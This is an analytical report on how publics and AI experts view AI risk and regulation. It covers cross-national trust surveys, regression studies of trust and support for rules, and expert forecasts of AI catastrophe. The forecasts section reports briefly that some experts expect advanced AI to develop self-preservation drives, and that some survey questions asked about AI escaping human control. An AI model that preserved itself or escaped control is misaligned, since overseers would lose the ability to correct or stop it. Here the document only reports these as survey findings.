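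Americans are more doubtful than most that their own country will regulate AI well. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys from the first half of 2025 in 25 countries. The surveys asked 28,333 people outside the US and 3,605 Americans how much they trusted their own country, the European Union (EU), the US and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentage with some or a lot of trust among people in seven of the countries, and the median (the middle value) of all 25.

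| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| UK | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| US | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| **Median of 25 countries** | **55** | **53** | **37** | **27** |

The conflict between wanting rules and distrusting the rule-maker is therefore mainly a problem in some countries. Germans who want strict rules on AI can usually look to two authorities they trust. Greeks and Nigerians trust every foreign power they were asked about, including China, more than their own state.

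Much of this trust seems to reflect people's general opinion of the regulator. People with a favourable view of the EU, the US or China are more likely to trust it to regulate AI, and in most countries supporters of the governing party are more likely to trust their own country to do so. In Poland, 61% of those who like the EU trust it to regulate AI, against 17% of those who don't. Few respondents probably knew much about the EU's record on AI.

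Pew's figures for the US depend on the wording of the question. In March 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, but 62% had little or no confidence in the US *government* to do so in 2024, and 67% in 2026. A real change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the lower figure falls between the two higher ones in time. People seem to think better of their country than of its government. The technology site dev.ua, summarising Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, against a global average of 54%.

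### Wanting rules from a government one doubts

A large minority of Americans must want more AI regulation while having little or no confidence in the government to carry it out. The share who want more regulation is 66%, and the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI is 67%. These add up to 133%, so at least 33% must hold both views, and as many as 66% could. Among Democrats, 74% hold each view, so at least 48% must hold both. Among Republicans, 61% hold each view, so at least 22% must hold both. These overlaps are rough because they combine separate surveys from February and October.

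The true overlap would be easy to calculate from a survey that included both questions, and the same goes for trust in peers. Quinnipiac, Navigator, AP-NORC, CBS and Annenberg all asked about AI policy, or at least its pace, but none has reported whether people who trust their friends or neighbours answer differently.

Perhaps people doubt the government but doubt the companies even more. Pew has asked about both, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the answers by party:

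| % with little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

In 2026 members of both parties doubt the government more than the companies, by 8 or 9 points. Only Democrats in 2024 fit the explanation. Laughlin's Morning Consult scores also count against it, because the federal government did worse than AI companies. But Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the *leaders* of AI companies, a larger share than doubt the government in any of these polls, so people who think of a chief executive rather than a firm may doubt the companies more than the government.

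Still, people can want both the government and companies to check AI systems without trusting the government more. Suppose a company catches half of the dangerous faults in its systems, and a government inspector catches three in ten of those the company missed. The share of faults that get through falls from 50% to 35%, so a person could have a low opinion of the inspector and sensibly want one anyway. This argument does not hold if the inspector does harm, for example by approving systems that the company would otherwise have kept testing. CBS's September results suggest this kind of reasoning, since people tended to think that companies would not manage AI responsibly by themselves and that companies and government should share the job.

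Another possibility is that "regulation" makes people think of experts while "government" makes them think of politicians. Navigator's ranking supports this, as does Quinnipiac's 86% for independent safety standards. But independent experts can't force a company to do anything unless a law gives them the power. People who choose experts may want the government to enforce rules that somebody else sets, which is roughly how many safety standards work. That would be a coherent position, though these polls did not ask about it directly.

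Low confidence can also mean that people expect the government not to try. Someone who thinks Washington is letting the companies do as they like will say both that it has done too little and that she has no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, because both answers express the same complaint. A science teacher in Utah made almost exactly this complaint to the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

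Pew's party figures fit this reading well. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who opposes slowing AI down. The share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose by 20 points, while the Republican share fell by 9. Government institutions cannot have changed that much in two years, so people must be judging, in good part, whoever is in charge. But most Republicans also doubt a government run by their own party, and this explanation is weaker for them.

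One explanation for this support is that survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing to "more regulation". Quinnipiac tested this by adding "even if it slows down AI development", and support barely fell. However, about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and for them a slowdown is another reason to say yes. Fox's December poll posed a harder choice, between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 8 in 10 still chose careful development.

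People also want to stay ahead of China. Quinnipiac found that 69% consider it important, and most of CBS's respondents wanted the US to develop AI faster than China, while also wanting AI development to slow down. But in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

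Polls would test support for regulation better if they asked people whether they would still want it if they personally lost something. Annenberg found that 57% of Americans expect AI to have a positive impact on medical research, so a pollster could ask whether people would accept stricter rules if new treatments arrived two years later. None of these polls did. Because respondents could agree without giving anything up, the totals are probably inflated by some unknown amount. But this can't explain all of the support, because people who were merely agreeing with whatever sounded responsible would not have distinguished so sharply between slowing down, pausing and stopping completely.

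The people who most want AI regulated also seem to trust the regulator least. Among Americans who expect AI's impact to be very negative, 83% told Annenberg that the government has done too little, compared with 43% of those who expect it to be very positive. In 19 of Pew's countries, people who are more concerned than excited about AI are less likely than those who are more excited to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 16% of the more concerned group trust their country to do so, compared with 51% of the more excited group. If the same holds within the US, worry about AI may lead people both to want regulation and to doubt the regulator, without either attitude causing the other.

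### How much the issue weighs in a vote

Many Americans who want more regulation of AI don't consider AI a top priority for the government. Navigator also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 21% chose AI, about as many as chose crime or taxes, while 41% chose healthcare, 44% chose the economy and jobs, and 61% chose inflation. Since 66% want more regulation, at least 45% of Americans want more rules on AI but did not choose it as one of their five issues.

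The 21% figure is up from 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September. Over the same ten months, support for more regulation rose by only six points. The year's events seem to have made people care more about AI without changing their opinion of it much.

Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to vote for. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half think it is the better one on AI. Fox News found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans in April, but so few people chose neither party that the question evidently gave voters little room to reject both. People who trust neither party presumably lean toward one when pressed, but that preference is unlikely to decide their vote.

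Local disputes over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, may matter more in elections. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Annenberg, which offered a neutral answer, found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. According to Claims Journal, rising electricity prices drove the backlash, and many candidates from both parties ran against the expansion of AI in the 2026 midterm elections. The results won't show whether people voted for these candidates because of their electricity bills or because they fear losing control of AI.

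## What experts and ordinary people each think about AI

Trust in friends or scientists can change what people think about AI only if those friends or scientists have views to pass on. On average, AI experts are much more hopeful about the technology than the public, but both groups worry that governments will regulate it too little. Experts also disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

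### Experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed American comparison of the two groups. For Pew Research Center, the researchers asked the same questions of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering.

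| % | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15 | 43 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| Extremely or very concerned about lost jobs | 25 | 56 |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
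| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56 | about 60 |

The largest gap is over personal benefit, and it is also the easiest to explain. AI experts make their living from AI, so they are probably right that it will be good for them, but that is little evidence of how it will affect a cashier. Experts are less hopeful than the public about some jobs. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs within 20 years, compared with 33% of the public.

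Experts and the public nearly agree on regulation. Among experts, 76% expect to benefit from AI and 56% worry that the government will regulate it too little, so at least 32% must hold both views. Someone who trusts one of these experts may therefore hear both optimism about AI and support for regulating it.

University and company experts differ more in their confidence in companies than experts as a whole differ from the public. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues' chapter of the same report, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The figure was 55% for all experts and 59% for the public. People tend to trust company scientists less than university scientists, so the experts they trust most are probably also the most critical of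 companies.

The expert averages depend on the mix of men and women who answered. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. McClain and colleagues did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

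### Do experts weigh risk differently?

Experts could be more positive about AI because they expect less harm from it, or because they mind the same harm less. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study, helps to separate these explanations. It compared 119 academics with 1,110 members of the public (1,100 in the analysis). Each person rated 15 scenarios chosen at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

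| | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The levels depend on which scenarios the researchers put on the list, so the differences between the groups are more informative.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much perceived risk and usefulness each count towards the overall rating. Ten extra points of risk lowered the overall rating by 2.0 points among academics and 3.6 among the public. Ten extra points of usefulness raised it by 6.2 points among academics and 7.0 among the public. They conclude that the public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, and academics about a third as much.

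However, the different weights explain almost none of the gap in the overall ratings. The academics' equation, which starts from −10.1, gives this result for the public's average ratings of risk and usefulness:

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) = −20.1

This is almost the same as the public's score of −19.7. So academics who saw as much risk and as little use in AI as the public does would, on average, dislike these scenarios about as much. The two groups differ mainly in what they expect from AI. Trust could therefore matter a good deal, since a trusted expert can more easily change someone's expectations than their tolerance for risk.

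The academics are a weak sample, because the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and published email addresses, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well-informed rather than as experts. The data are also old. The journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), came out in April, but the team collected the data in early 2023, according to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. At that time the academics thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control.

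### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

Surveys of researchers give very different impressions of how worried they are about extreme risks, largely because they ask different questions.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend. Even if both the 3% and the 4% are counted as worrying most about losing control of AI, they make up less than a tenth of respondents.

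The 3% measures what researchers worry about most, which can differ from what they think is possible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still name misinformation as her top worry because she thinks it is already happening.

In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the research project AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead. One version of its question asked for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. If nine researchers answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% and the mean 14%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as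 bad as extinction.

Critics object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain researchers are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that people underestimate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings.

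Self-selection is a problem for both surveys. About one in seven of the researchers invited answered the AI Impacts survey, and 7.6% answered the one by O'Donovan and colleagues. People alarmed about extinction may be more likely to answer one survey, and people annoyed by talk of extinction more likely to answer the other.

Forecasting exercises set a date and define the outcome, which makes the answers easier to compare. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute now also runs a regular panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

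| Who answered | Outcome | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 |
| Superforecasters, tournament | The same | 0.38 |
| Experts, 2026 panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2 |
| Experts, 2026 panel | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10 |
| Experts, 2026 panel | One AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62 |
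| Public, 2026 panel | The same | 35 |

In the last two rows, experts expect more harm than the public does, which reverses the pattern in the Pew and German surveys. This may be because experts expect AI to run more of the world's infrastructure, since the forecasters most often had cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure in mind. An expert could think both that AI will probably be good for the country and that it will probably cause a deadly accident.

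*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists answered questions over several rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. The study counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so this result is much less alarming than a 10% chance of mass death.

Long discussion hardly brought the two groups in the tournament closer, even though both gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to resolve the disagreement, with 22 people. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

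Part of the disagreement seems to be about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI training and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The groups overlap, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, which means at least 20% agreed with both. The least concerned knew the least about AI safety research. Reading it might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it.

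### What the public heard in 2026

The AI researchers who made the news in September 2026 mostly warned about the technology's dangers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key staff still at the company endorsed them, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

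Statements by people who resign in protest are poor evidence of what AI researchers think in general, because those people are likely to be more alarmed than colleagues who stay. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he didn't say how many believe this. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to regulate AI and slow its pace, according to Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'*. The letter shows that many insiders want regulation, but not how many of them expect extinction.

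Other experts disagreed in public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In an essay the following month, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) called predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His main argument is that nobody has shown AI can sustain its own improvement without people. Security experts, who were less alarmed than Coxon, argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight but not panic, according to Hall (2026) in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

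The warnings reached the public. Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, although one person can account for many views. A better measure is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a rise small enough to be chance.

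News reports can also misstate experts' warnings. Scripps News reported that Hubinger put the risk under 10%, when he had written that it was above 10%, so even readers who trusted him completely would have got his estimate wrong.

### Why trust in experts has no fixed direction

Because experts send different messages, trust in them can raise or lower support for regulation. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people support strict rules on AI and 60 of the 100 trust experts. Of those 60 people, 30 support the rules and 30 oppose them.

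Suppose the experts are reassuring, and one in five of the supporters who trust them drops the idea. That is 6 people, so support falls from 50 to 44. If the experts instead warn of disaster, and one in five of the opponents who trust them changes sides, support rises from 50 to 56. Both cases assume the same level of trust and the same rate of persuasion.

Trust in friends works the same way. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 80 of the 100 people trust their friends about AI, 60 with mostly worried friends and 20 with mostly relaxed ones, and that both groups start evenly divided on rules. If the worried friends persuade 6 opponents to support rules and the relaxed friends lead 2 supporters to drop their support, total support rises from 50 to 54.

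When half the people support rules at the start, the change in percentage points is

50 × t × k × (2w − 1),

where t is the share who trust the source, k is the share of persuadable listeners who change their minds and w is the share of trusting people whose source warns rather than reassures. For the friends, this is 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4. Trust affects only the size of the change, while the message determines its direction. If w is one half, the change is zero however much people trust the source. A survey could then find no link between trust in experts and support for rules even though experts had swayed many people, because the effects in each direction had cancelled out.

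In the United States, probably more than half of people's friends are worried about AI. The Pew survey found far more adults who were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, and the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But people choose their friends, so an enthusiast may well have enthusiastic friends.

What people hear from experts about AI depends on the year and the subject. In 2024, a typical AI expert was mostly optimistic about jobs and daily life, while someone following the news in September 2026 heard a good deal about extinction. There is a little evidence that people who trust experts come to share their optimism. Brauner and colleagues cite a Taiwanese study by Wen and Chen that linked respect for scientific authority to more positive views of AI.

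The example assumes that reassuring people about AI makes them want fewer rules. But many real experts are hopeful about AI and still want more regulation, so a listener who accepts both views could become less afraid of AI and more in favour of rules. Whether a message is about the danger or the rules may matter as much as who delivers it.

### Do people choose experts they already agree with?

All this assumes that people decide which experts to trust before they form an opinion about AI. But someone who already fears AI can decide that Hubinger is the real expert, and someone who finds such fears silly can prefer Klainerman.

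The same invented population shows why this is hard to rule out. Suppose the experts in the news are warning of disaster and nobody changes their mind about rules. Of the 50 supporters of rules, 36 say they trust these experts, as do 24 of the 50 opponents. So 60 people trust the experts, and 36 of them, or 60%, support rules. Support among those who trusted experts was also 60% in the earlier example, where the warnings did persuade people. Total support rose to 56 in that example and stays at 50 in this one, but a single poll can't show whether support has changed, because it has no earlier figure to compare with.

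The evidence that people choose experts this way is suggestive but thin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%, compared with 5% in a separate survey of AI researchers. Very worried people were apparently much more likely to attend. But the two surveys are not fully comparable, because the organisers changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and more than two years of AI progress separated them. Attending an event about a risk is also not quite the same as choosing which expert to believe about it.

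Other results suggest that trust in experts depends on more than agreement with them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, very concerned people were more likely than average to trust nobody, but few would do so if worried people simply trusted the experts who share their fears. Perceived risk also cannot explain much of the party gap in trust in AI scientists, because Republicans and Democrats see about the same amount of risk.

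Self-selection is also weaker when a warning makes national news than when people have to look for it. Few of the 69% who followed the calls for a slowdown probably sought out an expert to confirm their fears. Surveys could ask the same people about AI regulation before and after such news, and about their trust in scientists beforehand. This would help to distinguish people whom the experts persuaded from those who already agreed. Experiments that randomly assign the speaker or the message would also help.

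## Studies that relate trust to support for regulation

Few researchers have asked the same people whom they trust and how AI should be regulated, and reported how the answers were related. Those researchers mostly asked about trust in governments, companies or AI itself. No published study seems to include both trust in peers and trust in experts as predictors of support for AI regulation. The existing studies still give an idea of how strong such links are and how easily a link changes direction when researchers control for another variable.

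### Trust in government, companies and AI

Bullock and colleagues give the fullest account. They analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. Commercial online panels supplied the respondents, with targets to match the census on age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and region. The researchers measured three kinds of trust, each as an average of several answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

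- **Trust in government:** how far people trust governments as one of the parts that make up AI systems, whether governments can enforce rules on AI development effectively, and whether they have the power to regulate it.
- **Trust in AI companies:** how far people trust the companies, whether the creators of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) put safety before profit, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its versions, including future ones.
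- **Trust in AI:** how far people trust chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

On the direct question about trust, respondents gave governments an average rating of 3.09 and companies 3.42, both below the midpoint of 4. The score for trust in AI averaged 3.91.

The researchers also built two scores for support for regulation. The score for slowing AI combines answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow its development. The score for bans covers bans on sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and data centres for smarter-than-human AI. The averages were 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans.

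Bullock and colleagues then ran regressions in three steps, starting with age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, political leaning and exposure to AI, then adding the three kinds of trust, and finally perceived risk. They used seemingly unrelated regression, which fits the equations for slowing and for bans together. This allows for the possibility that people who support a slowdown more than the equation predicts often support bans more than predicted too.

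The table gives results in standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average. A value of 0.23 means that, among people alike on everything else in the model, those one standard deviation higher on trust in government are on average 0.23 standard deviations higher on support for regulation.

| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
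|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

All of these are statistically significant except the 0.05. Background traits alone explain 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust raises these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raises both to 46%.

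Support for slowing AI is more strongly associated with perceived risk than with trust in government. People who score one standard deviation higher on trust in government (1.56 points on the seven-point scale) support slowing AI by about a quarter of a point more. People who score one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (1.62 points) support slowing AI by about three-quarters of a point more and bans by almost a full point more.

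### Why trust in government points both ways

The paper's summary says that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but the raw answers show the opposite. Americans who expressed more trust in governments on the plain question were, on average, less keen to slow AI down (correlation −0.28) and less supportive of bans (−0.20).

Both results can be right because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI (0.62), and trust in companies and AI goes with less support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues repeated their regression with the plain question in place of the three-part score for government. The coefficients for slowing AI were then 0.09 for trust in government, −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in AI. Together with the correlations, they almost exactly reproduce the raw figure:

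0.09 + 0.68 × (−0.21) + 0.62 × (−0.38) = −0.29

The 0.09 is due to trust in government itself, and the rest is due to the trust in companies and AI that usually accompanies it.

Which figure matters depends on the question. A campaigner looking for supporters of a slowdown would find more of them among people who distrust governments, because such people usually distrust companies and AI as well. The 0.09 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what would happen if a government earned more trust while opinions of companies and AI stayed the same, but it applies only if the link is causal.

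People who trust one group tend to trust others, so a poll could easily find that people who trust scientists or their friends want less regulation only because they also trust AI companies.

The link between trust in government and support for regulation also looks weaker when the researchers measure trust with the plain question alone (0.09) instead of the full score (0.23). The other two questions in the score are about whether governments can regulate AI. Someone who thinks nobody could enforce the rules has little reason to want them, so much of the 0.23 probably reflects an expectation that regulation would work. Bullock and colleagues warn against reading the score as a measure of trust in government more broadly.

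### Perceived risk as the link between trust and policy

When the model includes perceived risk, trust in companies and trust in AI are about half as strongly associated with support for slowing AI. This is consistent with trust affecting support partly by changing how dangerous AI seems.

The table lets us calculate how strong this chain would have to be. In a linear regression of support on trust, the drop in the trust coefficient when risk is added equals the link from trust to risk multiplied by the link from risk to support. For trust in companies, the drop is −0.27 − (−0.14) = −0.13. The link from risk to support is 0.49, so the link from trust to risk must be −0.13 / 0.49, or about −0.27. The figures for bans also give about −0.27. For trust in AI, both columns give about −0.39.

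Trust in government has a coefficient of about +0.14. Among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trust governments more see slightly more risk. Perhaps they have heard official warnings and believed them, though the survey didn't measure this.

This calculation describes how the answers are correlated, and its result would be the same if perceived risk came before distrust. A person who has read about an AI disaster may conclude both that the companies are untrustworthy and that governments should slow them down. Perceived risk would then be a cause of the distrust, not a result of it.

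The questions about trust and risk also overlap. Someone who doubts that an AI's creators can control all its versions scores low on trust in companies, but that doubt is itself a belief about risk. Part of the link between trust and perceived risk therefore comes from the wording of the questions, so the chain is probably weaker than the calculation suggests.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, perceived risk was also associated with support for regulation. In their experiment with made-up proposals, people who saw AI as risky had a substantially larger preference for safety over innovation than people who saw it as an opportunity. Their views on whether governments or companies should write the rules depended much less on perceived risk. If trust in friends or scientists changes how dangerous AI seems, these results suggest that it would mainly affect how strict people want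 the rules to be, rather than who they want to write them.

### Surveys that find less of a role for trust

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in government, trust in technology firms or political ideology. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more. The sample of 14,239 respondents should have made it easy to detect a link as strong as the one Bullock and colleagues found for trust in companies.

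The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies measured different outcomes, since people who trust the companies can agree that "AI requires regulation" and still oppose a slowdown. The samples also differ, as one is American and the other pools seven countries, including China and South Africa. Inattention may also have obscured the results, because about 39% of respondents failed a check that they had read the question. But the link with perceived risk was still visible, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

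Trust doesn't consistently predict support for AI itself either. Zhang and Dafoe found no link between Americans' support for developing AI and whether they trusted any of the bodies in the survey to develop or manage it. This contrasts with the earlier findings on genetically modified food. In a later American survey, however, Yang, Krause and colleagues found that people with more trust in those who manage AI supported the technology more. The risks and benefits people saw in AI partly explained this link.

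In Spain, trust in the body that writes the rules seems to be what matters for support. *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) analysed an April 2025 online survey of 1,269 adults. Respondents rated their support, on a scale from 0 to 10, for regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.88, and about a third chose 10.

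The researchers' regression explains 23% of the differences in support. It includes trust in the Spanish parliament and the European Parliament, and how close people feel to the values of the Spanish government and the European Union (EU). Trust in the Spanish parliament was not associated with support, but each extra point of trust in the European Parliament went with 0.095 points more support, or almost one point out of ten from no trust to full trust. Closeness to EU values went with a larger difference, about one and a half points over the full scale. Since the EU's AI Act is the main law on AI in Spain, people may well have been thinking of the EU when they answered.

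The evidence on the European Parliament is weaker than the article suggests. The text reports a p-value below 0.01 for the link, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong less than once in a hundred times. But the coefficient is about 2.1 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The evidence for the link with EU values is stronger, with a coefficient more than three times its standard error.

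Spaniards who rated their politicians as competent were slightly less in favour of regulation, though the result falls just short of significance. Miranda Olivares and colleagues suggest that people who have confidence in their representatives may feel that the existing system works well enough. In the American survey, by contrast, people who believed that governments could regulate AI were more supportive of regulation. But the two surveys measured different beliefs, since a person can think politicians are competent and still doubt that any government can control AI companies.

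The strongest predictor of support for AI regulation in Spain was a preference for state intervention over free markets, measured by support for policies such as rent controls and climate laws. The researchers did not include perceived risk, so their results cannot show whether trust in the EU affects support for regulation by changing how dangerous people think AI is.

### Talking with friends about AI

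*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) comes closest to including peers. It uses a German survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, whom the polling firm forsa interviewed by telephone for the German government in June 2023. Forsa called random landline and mobile numbers, so the sample is better than most in this field. In the survey, 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

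The researchers modelled the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it. Software searched for the set of arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled copies, and kept the arrows that appeared reliably. They ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from opinions about AI to age or voting intention.

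Support for legal requirements varied most with people's views of the EU's proposed AI law. It was 93% among those who thought the law was not strict enough, 92% among those who thought it appropriate and 73% among those who thought it too strict. This is unsurprising, since someone who finds an AI law too strict is already sceptical of such laws. Only 23% had heard of the EU law, so most people presumably judged it from what the interviewer told them.

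Cremaschi and colleagues report that this opinion accounts for 32.9% of the variance in support. Their own percentages imply that differences between the groups make up only about 4.5% of all the variation in the answers, so 32.9% is probably a share of the variation that the network can predict.

About half of the respondents had discussed AI with friends or acquaintances. Whether they had done so accounted for only 0.1% of the variance in support on the researchers' measure. By comparison, 92% of those who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media wanted legal requirements, against 82% of those who hadn't. The survey recorded only whether people had talked with friends, not what the friends thought or whether respondents believed them.

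Support for legal requirements was also so high that it had little room to rise. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU law was not strict enough, against 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But combining these figures with the support in each group gives about 91% in favour of legal requirements among the most fearful and 88% among the least. Asking only whether there should be a law can therefore miss a large disagreement about how strict it should be.

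### Trust in science

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about AI and their trust in science. They measured concern as the average rating, from 1 to 7, of eight worries, such as fake images that sway an election, scams that use AI-generated phone calls, and AI robots that recommend cancer treatment. They controlled for respondents' experience with tools like ChatGPT, their views on innovation, and background traits including party and education.

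People with more trust in science were less concerned about AI and more in favour of developing it. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.17 points less concern and 0.22 points more support for development.

However, "trust in science" here is measured by a single question about whether science lets people overcome almost any problem or creates new problems in place of old ones. The answers reflect optimism about what science does for society, and are a poor measure of whether people believe scientists. Someone could trust AI researchers completely, hear from them that AI is dangerous, and answer that science creates new problems.

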